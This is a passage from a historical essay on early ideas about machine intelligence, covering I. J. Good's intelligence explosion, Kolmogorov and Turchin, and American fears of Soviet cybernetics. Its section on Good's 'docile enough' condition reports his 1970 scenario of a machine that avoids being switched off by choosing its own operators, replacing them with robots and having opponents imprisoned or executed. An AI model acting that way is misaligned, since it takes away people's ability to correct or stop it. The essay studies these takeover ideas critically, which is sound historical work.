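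He also knew more about Soviet computing than most of his American colleagues. He read Russian, visited the Soviet Union in 1965 and 1968, and was friendly with Andrei Ershov, a leading programmer in Novosibirsk. He increasingly disliked the Soviet system, but he did not turn against its programmers or describe machine intelligence as a weapon that one side had to build first.

McCarthy's most public contact with Soviet researchers was a chess match between computer programs. Alan Kotok and several other MIT students had written a chess program with McCarthy's guidance by 1962, and McCarthy took it to Stanford and improved it. During the 1965 visit he agreed to a match against a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, a centre of Soviet nuclear research. The programs played four games by telegraph in 1966 and 1967. The Moscow program won two and drew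 two, winning the match 3 to 1.

The Kotok-McCarthy program considered only a few plausible moves in each position and looked several moves ahead along those lines. This saved time, but the program missed the best move whenever it was not among those few. The Moscow program examined every legal move to a fixed depth. It drew the two games in which it searched three half-moves deep and won the two in which it searched five.

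The match is better evidence about programming methods than about which country was ahead. An American newspaper reader could have taken the result as another Sputnik, since the Soviet programmers won on a slower computer, but the American program was mostly student work from four years earlier, and MIT already had a stronger one. The program that searched everything beat the one that tried to choose sensible moves, as people do. Thirty years later, Deep Blue's designers won with a far more powerful version of exhaustive search. The last game ended in 1967, the year in which Simon and Newell had expected a computer to be world champion, but a good club player could have beaten either program.

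## I. J. Good on the ultraintelligent machine and human survival

The British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the term *intelligence explosion* for the rapid gain that would follow once machines could design better machines.

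Good was the son of a Jewish watchmaker who had left Poland for London to escape the pogroms. During the Second World War he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He was Turing's chief statistician for much of that time, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book about the dangers of AI. The two men talked about intelligent machines and played chess, and Good was the stronger player.

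Good went on to do other government work. The title page of a lecture he gave at IBM in 1959 lists him under the Royal Naval Scientific Service. In the 1965 paper he thanked a typist at IDA, presumably the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. In 1967 he moved to a university in Virginia, where his car had the number plate 007 IJG. His government work gave him more reason than most academics to think about war with the Soviet Union and to keep his thoughts out of print.

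### What threatened human survival

Good did not say what humanity needed saving from. After the opening sentence he turned to the brain, which he thought engineers would have to understand better before they could build the machine. Most of the paper is about the brain, and his case for building the machine takes up only about four pages. Good modified a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which brain cells that are active together strengthen their connections. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons.

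Good came closest to naming a threat when he remarked that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". The problems created by "men" could include nuclear war, but he could equally have meant pollution, overpopulation or bad government.

Barrat is more definite. He writes that Good felt people were beset by problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and he sets the paper against the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the war in Southeast Asia. But he does not quote Good on any of these, and at one point he says only that Good "might have been thinking" about such problems. Rough Type's *The last invention* makes the same connection, describing Good as writing "in the shadow of the bomb".

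The dates do not fit Barrat's list very well. Good completed his first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's death, according to a note in the paper reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He had already described the explosion in his IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), and in 1962 he cited that lecture and a page he had published in a statistics journal in 1951. He gave one of the talks behind the 1965 paper in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis. The crisis may therefore have influenced the sentence about survival, but it cannot have given him the argument, which he had already made by 1959.

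Good gave a technical reason for writing the paper. In 1996 he told a former pupil that studying artificial neural networks, which he had assessed for IBM, had moved him to write it. Another friend, the statistician Golde Holtzman, told Barrat that three things stirred Good's feelings, and listed the Second World War, the Holocaust and Turing's fate but not nuclear war.

Good probably did have nuclear war in mind, as one danger among several. Few people in 1963 could have written about human survival without thinking of it, and he had discussed American and Russian machines in print the year before. But this is an inference from the period and his other work. The sentence also had a practical purpose, since it introduced his case for building a very expensive machine.

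### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument takes up three sentences of the 1965 paper. Spelled out, with one step that he left implicit, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the improvements would keep coming (the implicit step).
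5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough.

Turing had said little about how machines would keep improving once they surpassed people. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines worked from a description of themselves, but his design left open where the description of a better machine would come from. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines itself.

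Few people would dispute that designing machines is an intellectual activity, although building them also takes materials, factories and experiments. Good's argument depends much more on whether people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, whether later improvements stay large enough to matter, and whether the machine is docile.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) used evolution to try to show that an ultraintelligent machine is possible. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors were human for only about the last million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to Newton as a baby only a small percentage more again. People could educate this machine, teach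 it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

This argument relies on evolutionary time, which is a poor measure of engineering difficulty. Language is very recent by evolutionary standards, yet Good himself thought that near-perfect machine translation would need a deep analysis of meaning, including the logic of analogy.

In 1965 Good relied on a rough cost estimate instead. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. The factor of two is a guess, though more cautious than the small percentage he used in 1962.

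The step from one better machine to an explosion is harder to defend. Suppose people build a machine that is far better than they are at designing machines. It should be able to improve on their best design, which is itself, if a better design is possible. The same goes for the next machine, so each generation is better than the last. But this says nothing about the size of the improvements. Let Iₙ be the intelligence of the nth machine on some scale, and rₙ the proportional gain its successor makes, so that

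Iₙ₊₁ = (1 + rₙ)Iₙ

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the machine 25 generations later is almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the machines keep improving, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Every machine in the second series designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but there is no explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is one of the most doubtful steps in his argument.

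Good had considered some of the difficulties in 1962. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have problems of organisation it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can be too large. He thought this might explain why genius is close to madness and why people are not cleverer than they are, but he preferred other explanations, such as that people with larger heads would be top-heavy. He also considered whether machines might never get beyond fast, uninspired work. Then the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling. An editor commented at the end of the chapter that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

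The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the question again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treating the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an open problem. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, so prominent people in the field now think Good's idea deserves serious study.

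### "Docile enough"

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Barrat points out that the condition implies people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it.

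Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, is close to circular, because a machine that gives honest advice about its own restraints is already obedient in the way that matters most. If the machine is not obedient, it may give bad advice, and people may not be clever enough to notice. Good did not explain how to make the machine docile.

Good was a little more specific in a 1959 lecture, quoted in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He said that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives,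 and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. The missile example is also a good answer to Samuel, since a missile is dangerous even though it has no will.

By 1970 Good had also thought about the power switch, which Turing had mentioned in his 1951 talk. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, explained why turning the machine off might not be simple:

- The machine could recommend its own operators, and recommend that they be well paid.
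- It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
- It could then replace them with robots.
- It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed.

At first the machine only gives advice, and people have sensible reasons to take it. Butler's machines gained power in a similar way, but Good's machine plans the outcome. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

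In 1982 Good again suggested asking the machine for help. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve the problems that seemed to stand in the way of an ethical machine, so one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and have it solve them. As in 1965, this works only if the machine is already trustworthy.

Good thought some human societies had been worse than human extinction would be. In 1970 he wrote that if machines took over and people died out, the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but it would apparently be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested. If the machines were not conscious, this "zombie world" would have a value of zero. He preferred that to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought those had negative value. This comparison gives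 no reason to prefer the zombie world to a tolerable human society.

### A million times Keynes

In 1959 Good suggested that a machine able to start designing better machines would cost $100 million. In 1962 his estimate was 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He said he had put the cost so high because the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He added that he might have overestimated, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. He thought the machine would be "cheap at the price" either way.

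In the 1965 paper, Good also estimated what the machine would be worth. He started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. That is £10¹⁷, more than two million years of Britain's national output at the time. But he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machine might instead make humanity redundant.

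The unit is a joke, but the remark about the sign is important. Suppose the machine is worth +V if it goes well and −V if it goes badly, and the chance of its going well is p. The expected value is

pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

When V is a megakeynes, a construction cost of a few hundred million dollars hardly affects the result. Building the machine is worthwhile if p is above one half and a disaster if p is below it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the machine turns out to be docile. Good did not give a value for p.

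### Four forecasts

Good made at least four forecasts in eleven years. Muehlhauser (2016) collected them from the original papers for a study of early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project.

| Year | What Good forecast | When | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | Only if someone builds it within 100 years, which he thought "odds on" |
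| 1962 | The explosion in science and the machines that cause it | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | No probability given |

In 1959 Good predicted an artificial brain in twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which means 13 to 30 years, or between about 1972 and 1989. Multiplying and dividing, instead of adding and subtracting, makes the range extend further on the late side. This is sensible because a project can overrun by a long time, but can only finish early by less than its expected length.

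The condition weakens the forecast considerably. Good was estimating how long the work would take if anyone completed it by 2059, and "odds on" means only "more likely than not". For example, suppose he put the chance of success by 2059 at 60 per cent and, given that success, the chance that it would come between 1972 and 1989 at 80 per cent. The overall chance of an artificial brain in those years would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. Good did not give these figures, but any reasonable ones would have a similar effect. Quoting him as predicting an artificial brain in twenty years makes him sound much surer than he was.

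Good's central date for the machine moved from 1979 in his 1959 forecast to 1994 in his 1970 forecast, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24. His 1965 forecast was the most cautious of the four, since it allowed 35 years and claimed only a better than even chance. Like Simon, Good expected the machine far too early, but he stated his uncertainty and revised his dates.

### American and Russian oracles

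Good opens his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine with human survival and doesn't mention rival states there. He had written about them in a 1962 chapter. He wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, run by the United Nations, because several "futuristic oracles" might come into conflict.

But Good did not think conflict was inevitable if America and Russia built the first two ultraintelligent machines. The machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". Good called this a possible route to world government, and ended with "Oracles of the world unite!", a play on the communist slogan.

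Good did not explain why the machines would agree. If each government had given its machine the aim of serving its own country, the machines would have the same conflicts as the governments. Good may have assumed that very intelligent machines would see that they had more to gain from cooperation. That is possible, but it needs an argument, and von Neumann's opinions on bombing Moscow suggest that high intelligence does not guarantee a preference for cooperation. The joke about the oracles makes it unlikely that Good meant the summit as a serious plan. He was probably more serious about the danger of conflict, and in 1970 he again proposed using computers to reduce it, this time through "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries.

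Other writers were less hopeful. In 1966 D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, the novel on which the film was later based, about supercomputers built by the two superpowers. That year C. M. Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, argued that competition would force governments to hand over power. A government would get worse advice if it kept information from its machine, but would in effect surrender control of the country if it shared everything. Cade thought that any major nation led by such an intelligence would soon dominate the others, so somebody would build one, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere". Butler's treatise-writer had made a similar argument about individuals.

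### "He thinks we are lemmings"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he sent but nobody read out at the ceremony. After his death his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes a passage in which Good writes about himself in the third person. Good described his sentence about survival as his words "during the Cold War" and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

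Good did not explain how competition would have this effect. He probably meant something like Cade's argument that a country holding back cannot be sure its rivals will do the same, so all of them go ahead even if they would all be safer stopping. In 1962 he had hoped that rival machines would merge and that the United Nations would control the result, but by 1998 he thought rivalry was the reason nobody could stop. He had also decided that the sign, in the terms of the 1965 paper, was probably negative.

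The passage is fairly strong evidence of what Good believed in 1998. In it he states his current opinion in his own words, without an interviewer to prompt him. It ends by repeating a line from the 1965 paper, that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", which is consistent with Good having written it. Pendleton had worked with him since 1980, and she told Barrat that he had changed his mind before she found the document.

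The quotation also calls for caution because it comes through a single writer, whose book argues that AI may end the human era and who could use it to support that argument. The biography was playful, the passage is only a few sentences long, and Good only "suspects" that the word should change. He gives one reason and no dates or probabilities, which is unusual for him.

The passage is much weaker evidence of what Good thought in the 1960s. He connects his old sentence with the Cold War, which gives some support to Barrat's account of what Good had feared. But he was writing more than thirty years later, and he says only that the sentence dates from the Cold War. He doesn't say that the danger he had in mind was a Soviet attack.

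Barrat's term for the change, a "U-turn", fits the opening sentence but exaggerates how much Good's thinking changed overall. Good had written about extermination in 1959, about redundancy in 1965, and in 1970 about a machine that imprisons its opponents. He had always thought the explosion could turn out well or badly. In 1998, for the first time, he expected it to turn out badly and blamed competition between countries.

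In March 2005 Virginia Tech, Good's former university, reissued a short version of the 1965 paper as a technical report. Its first sentence still contained the word "survival". Reprints normally keep the original wording, so this is hardly evidence that he had changed his mind again, though a footnote could easily have corrected it publicly.

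## Soviet researchers and the American fear of falling behind

By 1998 Good believed that competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines. A milder form of that competition worried some of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962. They feared that the Soviet Union would soon run its whole economy by computer, not that machines would replace humanity. Soviet researchers at the time were arguing about whether a machine could live or think, only a few years after the Soviet press had denounced the subject as a capitalist fraud.

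### From pseudo-science to the party programme

The Soviet press attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s, during Stalin's campaigns against Western influence in science. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch quotes critics who called cybernetics "a modish pseudo-science" and "a reactionary imperialist utopia". They claimed that capitalists wanted obedient machines to replace striking workers, and "indifferent metallic monsters" to replace soldiers who had consciences. They also accused cybernetics of serving aggressive military plans, which was inconsistent because a pseudo-science would have been of little use for building weapons.

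Like Wiener, these critics connected automatic machines with war, but they blamed capitalism for the danger. They attacked Wiener even though he had refused to work on missiles, and at least one of them had not read him. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Soviet libraries withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics* after a writer named Agapov attacked it, and a later critic took his arguments largely from Agapov's article. The Soviet Union condemned the West for working on military computers while secretly working on its own.

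The campaign against cybernetics ended soon after Stalin died in 1953. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, introduces the first favourable article on cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press, by S. L. Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and A. A. Lyapunov. In 1955 the philosophy journal Voprosy filosofii published a piece by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman, which appeared in Czech the next year as Kolman (1956), *Co je to kybernetika* ("What Is Cybernetics"). In January 1959 Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral, took charge of a new Cybernetics Council at the Academy of Sciences. The council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just before a congress at which the Communist Party wrote cybernetics into its programme. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

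By then the word "cybernetics" covered much more in Russian than in English. Geneticists, whose work Stalin's favoured biologists had suppressed, could resume it as "biological cybernetics", and economists who used mathematics became "economic cyberneticians". Soviet scientists therefore had practical reasons to join the movement, whatever they thought about intelligent machines.

### Kolmogorov on living and thinking machines

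Andrei Kolmogorov (1903–1987), one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, made the boldest Soviet case for thinking machines in his lecture "Automata and Life". He gave it at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961, six days before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. He had prepared it for staff and graduate students in mathematics, but it became a public event. An English text appears in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis, 1968), a Soviet collection that the US Army had translated.

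Kolmogorov started from a definition by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who had called life the form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov thought this had been correct while people knew only life on Earth. But space travellers might meet highly organised beings made of something else, perhaps in the shape of a mould spread over rocks. To recognise such beings as alive or thinking, people would need to define life and thought by what a system does, whatever it is made of. For example, they might agree that a being thinks if one can sensibly discuss the problems of modern science or literature with it. He argued that anyone who accepts such a definition must also accept that people could in principle create living and thinking beings.

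This resembles Turing's imitation game, which Kolmogorov mentioned. He thought Turing's question, whether a machine could pass for a human being, was simpler and shorter than his own but missed the main point. Kolmogorov wanted to know whether people could create new life that was as highly organised as they are and perhaps quite unlike them.

The conclusion follows from the definition only if a machine can do what the definition requires. Kolmogorov could not show this, so he tried to remove the reasons for thinking it impossible. One was the argument from mathematical logic that a machine with fixed rules cannot settle certain questions, which Turing had also answered. Kolmogorov replied that the argument is based on an ideal thinker who can answer any question and calculate without limit, and that people cannot think by that standard either.

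Another objection was that the brain has too many cells for any machine to match. Kolmogorov answered that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. He said a slalom skier processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. He therefore expected a model of conscious thought to need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

He did think that machines would have limits, and he explained them with a classification of numbers. Suppose a device has n on-off switches. The switches have 2ⁿ possible settings, and the number of different rules that assign a yes or a no to every setting is

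2^(2ⁿ)

For three switches this gives 256 rules, which a person can write out, but for five it gives 4,294,967,296, which is too many. Kolmogorov therefore called three a "small" number for a person, and put the figure for a machine at about ten. A person or machine can go through a "medium" number of things one by one, but cannot try all their combinations. For a "large" number, it is possible only to devise a system of names. He suspected that some easily stated problems can be solved only by searching through a large number of cases, which no machine could do, however advanced. If he was right, machines could still surpass people, but even Good's series of ever better machines would be unable to solve some problems.

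Kolmogorov was scornful of what programs had achieved. He described a music program that stores, say, 70 songs, looks for one that contains the last four notes it has produced, and copies the note that follows. If the program matches seven notes instead of four, it copies one song to the end, and if it matches two, it has too many choices and produces a jumble. Simon had cited a computer that composed music as one of the successes behind his 1957 predictions. Kolmogorov thought such programs imitated only the outward features of music, because nobody could yet say how a being that wants music differs from one that does not.

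At the end of the lecture, Kolmogorov said that many people find it degrading to be a material system of finite complexity that a machine could imitate. He called the fear of such imitation "silly and senseless." Unlike Turing, who had expected thinking machines to humble the species, he wanted people to feel satisfaction that human beings can create such complicated and wonderful things, when not long ago they had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible.

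Kolmogorov's answer addresses the fear of being copied, but not the fear of being overtaken or ruled, since people can be proud of a machine and still lose to it. He mentioned takeover only in passing, when he praised a witty story by the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity. He said that creating highly organised living beings was beyond the technology of the day, and he gave no date for it. He believed that people could in principle build their intellectual equals, which is a weaker claim than the view that machines will succeed humanity.

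### Berg and Kolman reply

The lecture made Kolmogorov's superiors uneasy before it was in print. When a youth magazine prepared to publish a popular summary by his colleague N. G. Rychkova, Berg asked him to explain himself. In *Письмо А. И. Бергу* ("Letter to A. I. Berg"), Kolmogorov (1961) replied that he was afraid his theses would cause great arguments, though he thought the ideas were not new and that many Soviet colleagues shared them. He added that if the president of the Academy of Sciences found the summary quite unacceptable, the editors would listen to him. The magazine published the summary that October and November.

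In a note to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy, Kolmogorov wondered whether it had been wise to tell Berg in one of his theses that the real achievements of cybernetics were much more modest than popular books and articles made them sound. Berg was the most powerful patron of cybernetics, and its supporters were promising the government a great deal. Kolmogorov was not worried about his thesis on artificial life.

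The commentary published with *Письмо А. И. Бергу* quotes Berg as writing in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think. That same year he promised that the Soviet Union would build communism with electronic machines. These views were compatible because planning steel production by computer does not require the computer to think.

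Kolman published a full reply to Kolmogorov in the 1968 collection. He argued that people are the product of natural evolution while machines are the product of human labour, so anything a machine can do, even reproduce and improve itself, comes from its designer. He quoted an earlier encyclopedia article in which Kolmogorov had written that machines carry out only auxiliary operations for purposes set by people. He also accused Kolmogorov of winning the argument by broadening his definitions. With a broad enough definition, he wrote, there is no difference between a dog and a chair, since both have four legs.

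The joke points to a real weakness, because Kolmogorov's conclusion depends on his choice of definition. But his example of a functional test, discussing modern literature, was demanding, and a chair would fail it. Kolman's own argument has the same flaw as Samuel's reply to Wiener, since where a machine got its abilities does not settle what it can do with them. Kolman conceded that future devices might perform all the functions of life but denied that they would be alive, without explaining what they would lack.

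In their foreword, Berg and colleagues took a more distinctively Marxist line. They noted that some scholars were discussing the prospect of machines displacing people, and objected that intelligence arises from work and language within a society, so it makes no sense to speak of an intelligent being outside one. This objection is reasonable for a machine that has never dealt with anyone. It is weaker against Turing's proposal to educate a child machine, and it doesn't apply to machines that take part in human work.

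### Valentin Turchin's metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010) came closer than Kolmogorov to a theory of what might follow present-day humans. He was a physicist who moved into computing and created Refal, a programming language widely used in the Soviet Union. His book, *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977), describes evolution from the first living cells to modern science as a series of *metasystem transitions*, in which several existing systems come together under a new level of control. Something the environment used to fix then becomes open to trial and error.

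Turchin's main example is human thought. An animal associates two things when it has met them together, so its experience determines its associations. In his chapter on the origin of thought, Turchin argues that human beings gained control over this process. A man who needs to drive in a nail and has no hammer may notice a bronze bust of Napoleon on the table. He has never connected busts with nails, but he can imagine hitting the nail with the bust and then try it. Turchin sums this up in the formula "control of associating = thinking". Language, critical thinking and science were further steps in the series.

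Turchin put machines into the sequence in *From Step to Step*, a chapter on technology. People made tools, then tools for making tools. In the eighteenth century they added engines to move the tools, and in his own day they were adding computers to control the engines. He considered this last step a metasystem transition and compared computers to an animal's nervous system. He wrote that automation was giving production "the character of an autonomous, self-controlling system".

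That phrase sounds like Butler, but Turchin was describing a transition within human culture, which he regarded, with all its people and tools, as a single "super-being". He pointed out that a metasystem transition can happen "in the provinces", at a low level of a system, and improve the whole without taking it over. He saw the computer as a new organ of the super-being and human beings as the super-being's permanent moving force.

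In the book's closing chapter, Turchin argued that people would keep their place at the top. He considered an action creative only if it went beyond the existing system of rules. Once people have found the system in an activity, they can in principle hand it to a machine and move on to work that is still creative. The boundary between creative and uncreative work is therefore "steadily crawling upward". He expected machines to process scientific information, and later to set up experiments on their own under general instructions.

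Turing had started from the same observation in 1947 but concluded that the machine would replace the computer's masters as well as its servants, whereas Turchin concluded that the masters would always find something new to do. Turchin relied on his definition of creativity, under which anything a computer does within an existing system is uncreative. If a machine could find new systems for itself, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would, the general theory of metasystem transitions would allow it to become the next level of control. Turchin thought human beings were very probably the crown of cosmic evolution, but his only evidence was that there was no sign of anything higher.

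Turchin did later describe a successor to humanity, though one formed from people. In 1990 he and Joslyn predicted in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* that people would join their nervous systems directly and merge into "super-beings", as single cells had once merged into organisms. Some would refuse, and those who accepted would be the ones to explore the cosmos. Bernal had imagined a similar division of humanity in 1929.

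By then Turchin had long since left the Soviet Union. In 1968 he signed letters against the persecution of dissidents and wrote an essay, "The Inertia of Fear", that readers passed around in typescript. He attacked what was left of Stalinism and called for democratic reform. According to the historian Loren Graham's foreword, Turchin's institute demoted him for defending the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973 and dismissed him the following July. He chaired the Moscow branch of Amnesty International until the authorities forced him to emigrate in 1977. A Soviet publisher had accepted *The Phenomenon of Science*, which reviewers had praised, but dropped it because of his politics.

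There is some tension between Turchin's book and his politics. He called for "scientific control of society" and compared society to an organism, in which no cell has a vote. He acknowledged that, in a vulgarised form, the comparison could easily lead to the idea of a fascist-type totalitarian state. Part of his answer was that people can use science to predict the results of their actions, but not to decide what to strive for, which remains a free choice. This limits what scientists may claim to know, but it would not stop a government from choosing the goal itself and using science to impose it, as Turchin knew from his experience of his own government.

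Turchin was much less interested in rivalry between states. He reported that the number of scientists was doubling every seven years in the Soviet Union and every ten in the United States, but he treated this as part of the growth of one human organism rather than as a race.

### A computer network for the planned economy

The Soviet plans that alarmed Americans were for managing the economy with computers, and had little to do with Kolmogorov's or Turchin's ideas. Soviet officials set production targets for the whole country, which required an enormous amount of information about what factories had, made and needed. In 1961 Kitov proposed treating the economy as a "complex cybernetic system". Regional computer centres would collect and process the data, then send the results back to planners and managers, who could correct departures from the plan. Linking the centres would create a single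 automated system for controlling the national economy.

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, became the best-known advocate of this idea. Flores notes that Kitov had proposed his "big computer" earlier, but that Glushkov designed OGAS, the planned nationwide system. Historians of Soviet computing remember him above all for this project, but it is poor evidence of what he expected from machine intelligence. A computer can track a whole country's steel and grain without understanding anything, and the plan left people to set the economy's goals.

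The network was never built. Planning by computer would have taken decisions away from the officials who usually made them, and Gerovitch describes in his Baltic Worlds essay how they gradually weakened the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganisations. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own network, to let civilians share it. The ministry refused because it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting none, and it feared that neither would get any if they cooperated.

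### "We are finished"

The CIA had set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961 its researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic methods to "the shaping of society as a whole", including the education of a "New Communist Man". On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who led the work, spoke at the home of Defence Secretary Robert McNamara to an audience that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Ford described the Soviet commitment to cybernetics as a serious threat to Western society before news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him.

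Two days later, Ford sent a summary to the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA took no official position on the matter. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to warn Robert Kennedy that the Soviets had committed themselves fully to cybernetics and stood to gain "a tremendous advantage" from it. By 1970, he wrote, "self-teaching computers" might control whole complexes of Soviet industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

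Schlesinger predicted that the Soviet Union would outproduce the United States. Although he wrote when the two countries were close to nuclear war, he did not suggest that computers would start one, or that they would take control of the Soviet Union too. The people who feared Soviet computers were thinking about economic and political power. Kolmogorov took thinking machines much more seriously than they did, but his lecture does not mention war or America. Like Berg, Kolman and Turchin, he is not known to have connected machine succession with the danger of war.

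An Air Force colonel came closest to a fear of machine rule when he warned that Americans might one day have a system imposed on them from a "cybernated, world-powerful command and control center in Moscow". This was Dubarle's governing machine under foreign control, and the rulers would still have been human.

CIA analysts went on making specific claims, which Gerovitch compares with what the Soviets had built.

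| What the Americans expected | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|
| 1964: architects are drawing up plans for a national economic information centre in Moscow, on a site already chosen | The institute responsible worked in a few crowded rooms without a computer, and got its own building only in the mid-1970s |
| 1965: computer centres will be connected region by region by 1967 | In 1967 the institute received its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and installed it in a local high school |
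| 1966: some 350 computer centres might become nodes in the government's "nervous system" | Centres rarely had more than one machine and were not linked to any network |

The institute's first network had two computers, and in 1968 all of Soviet Lithuania had nine computers. Soviet programmers could do good work on poor equipment, as their chess win over McCarthy's program showed, but a national network needed many computers.

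The CIA's analysts went wrong mainly because they mistook what enthusiasts were publishing for what the government had decided. Berg and his colleagues wrote about communism and electronic machines to persuade officials who had not yet agreed to fund the work. The analysts were more careful about artificial intelligence itself. A separate CIA report on Soviet research in that field called it a "far-out" subject that scientists had only begun to explore, and said that nobody could yet evaluate its potential. But it added that if artificial intelligence greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy, it would strengthen "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". The argument has some force, because a machine that can plan everything is more useful to a central planner than to a country of competing firms. But the history of OGAS suggests that a single chain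 of command also gives each ministry along it a chance to reject a project.

### The president's panel

In November 1962 Schlesinger raised the matter with President Kennedy, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner had been at MIT and regarded Wiener as his mentor. His panel included the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Simon said that he was a member too.

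Arrow wrote in a letter of 1 November, before Kennedy had asked for the panel, that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American companies were already doing. The Soviets were collecting huge amounts of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He also doubted that computers would do as much for economic policy as better information would, and thought they might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

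Wiesner thought talk of a "cybernetics gap" was ridiculous. The phrase recalled the "missile gap", an alleged Soviet lead in missiles that had turned out not to exist. In 1964, after leaving the White House, he went to the Soviet Union to look for the results of its "cybernetics binge", and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

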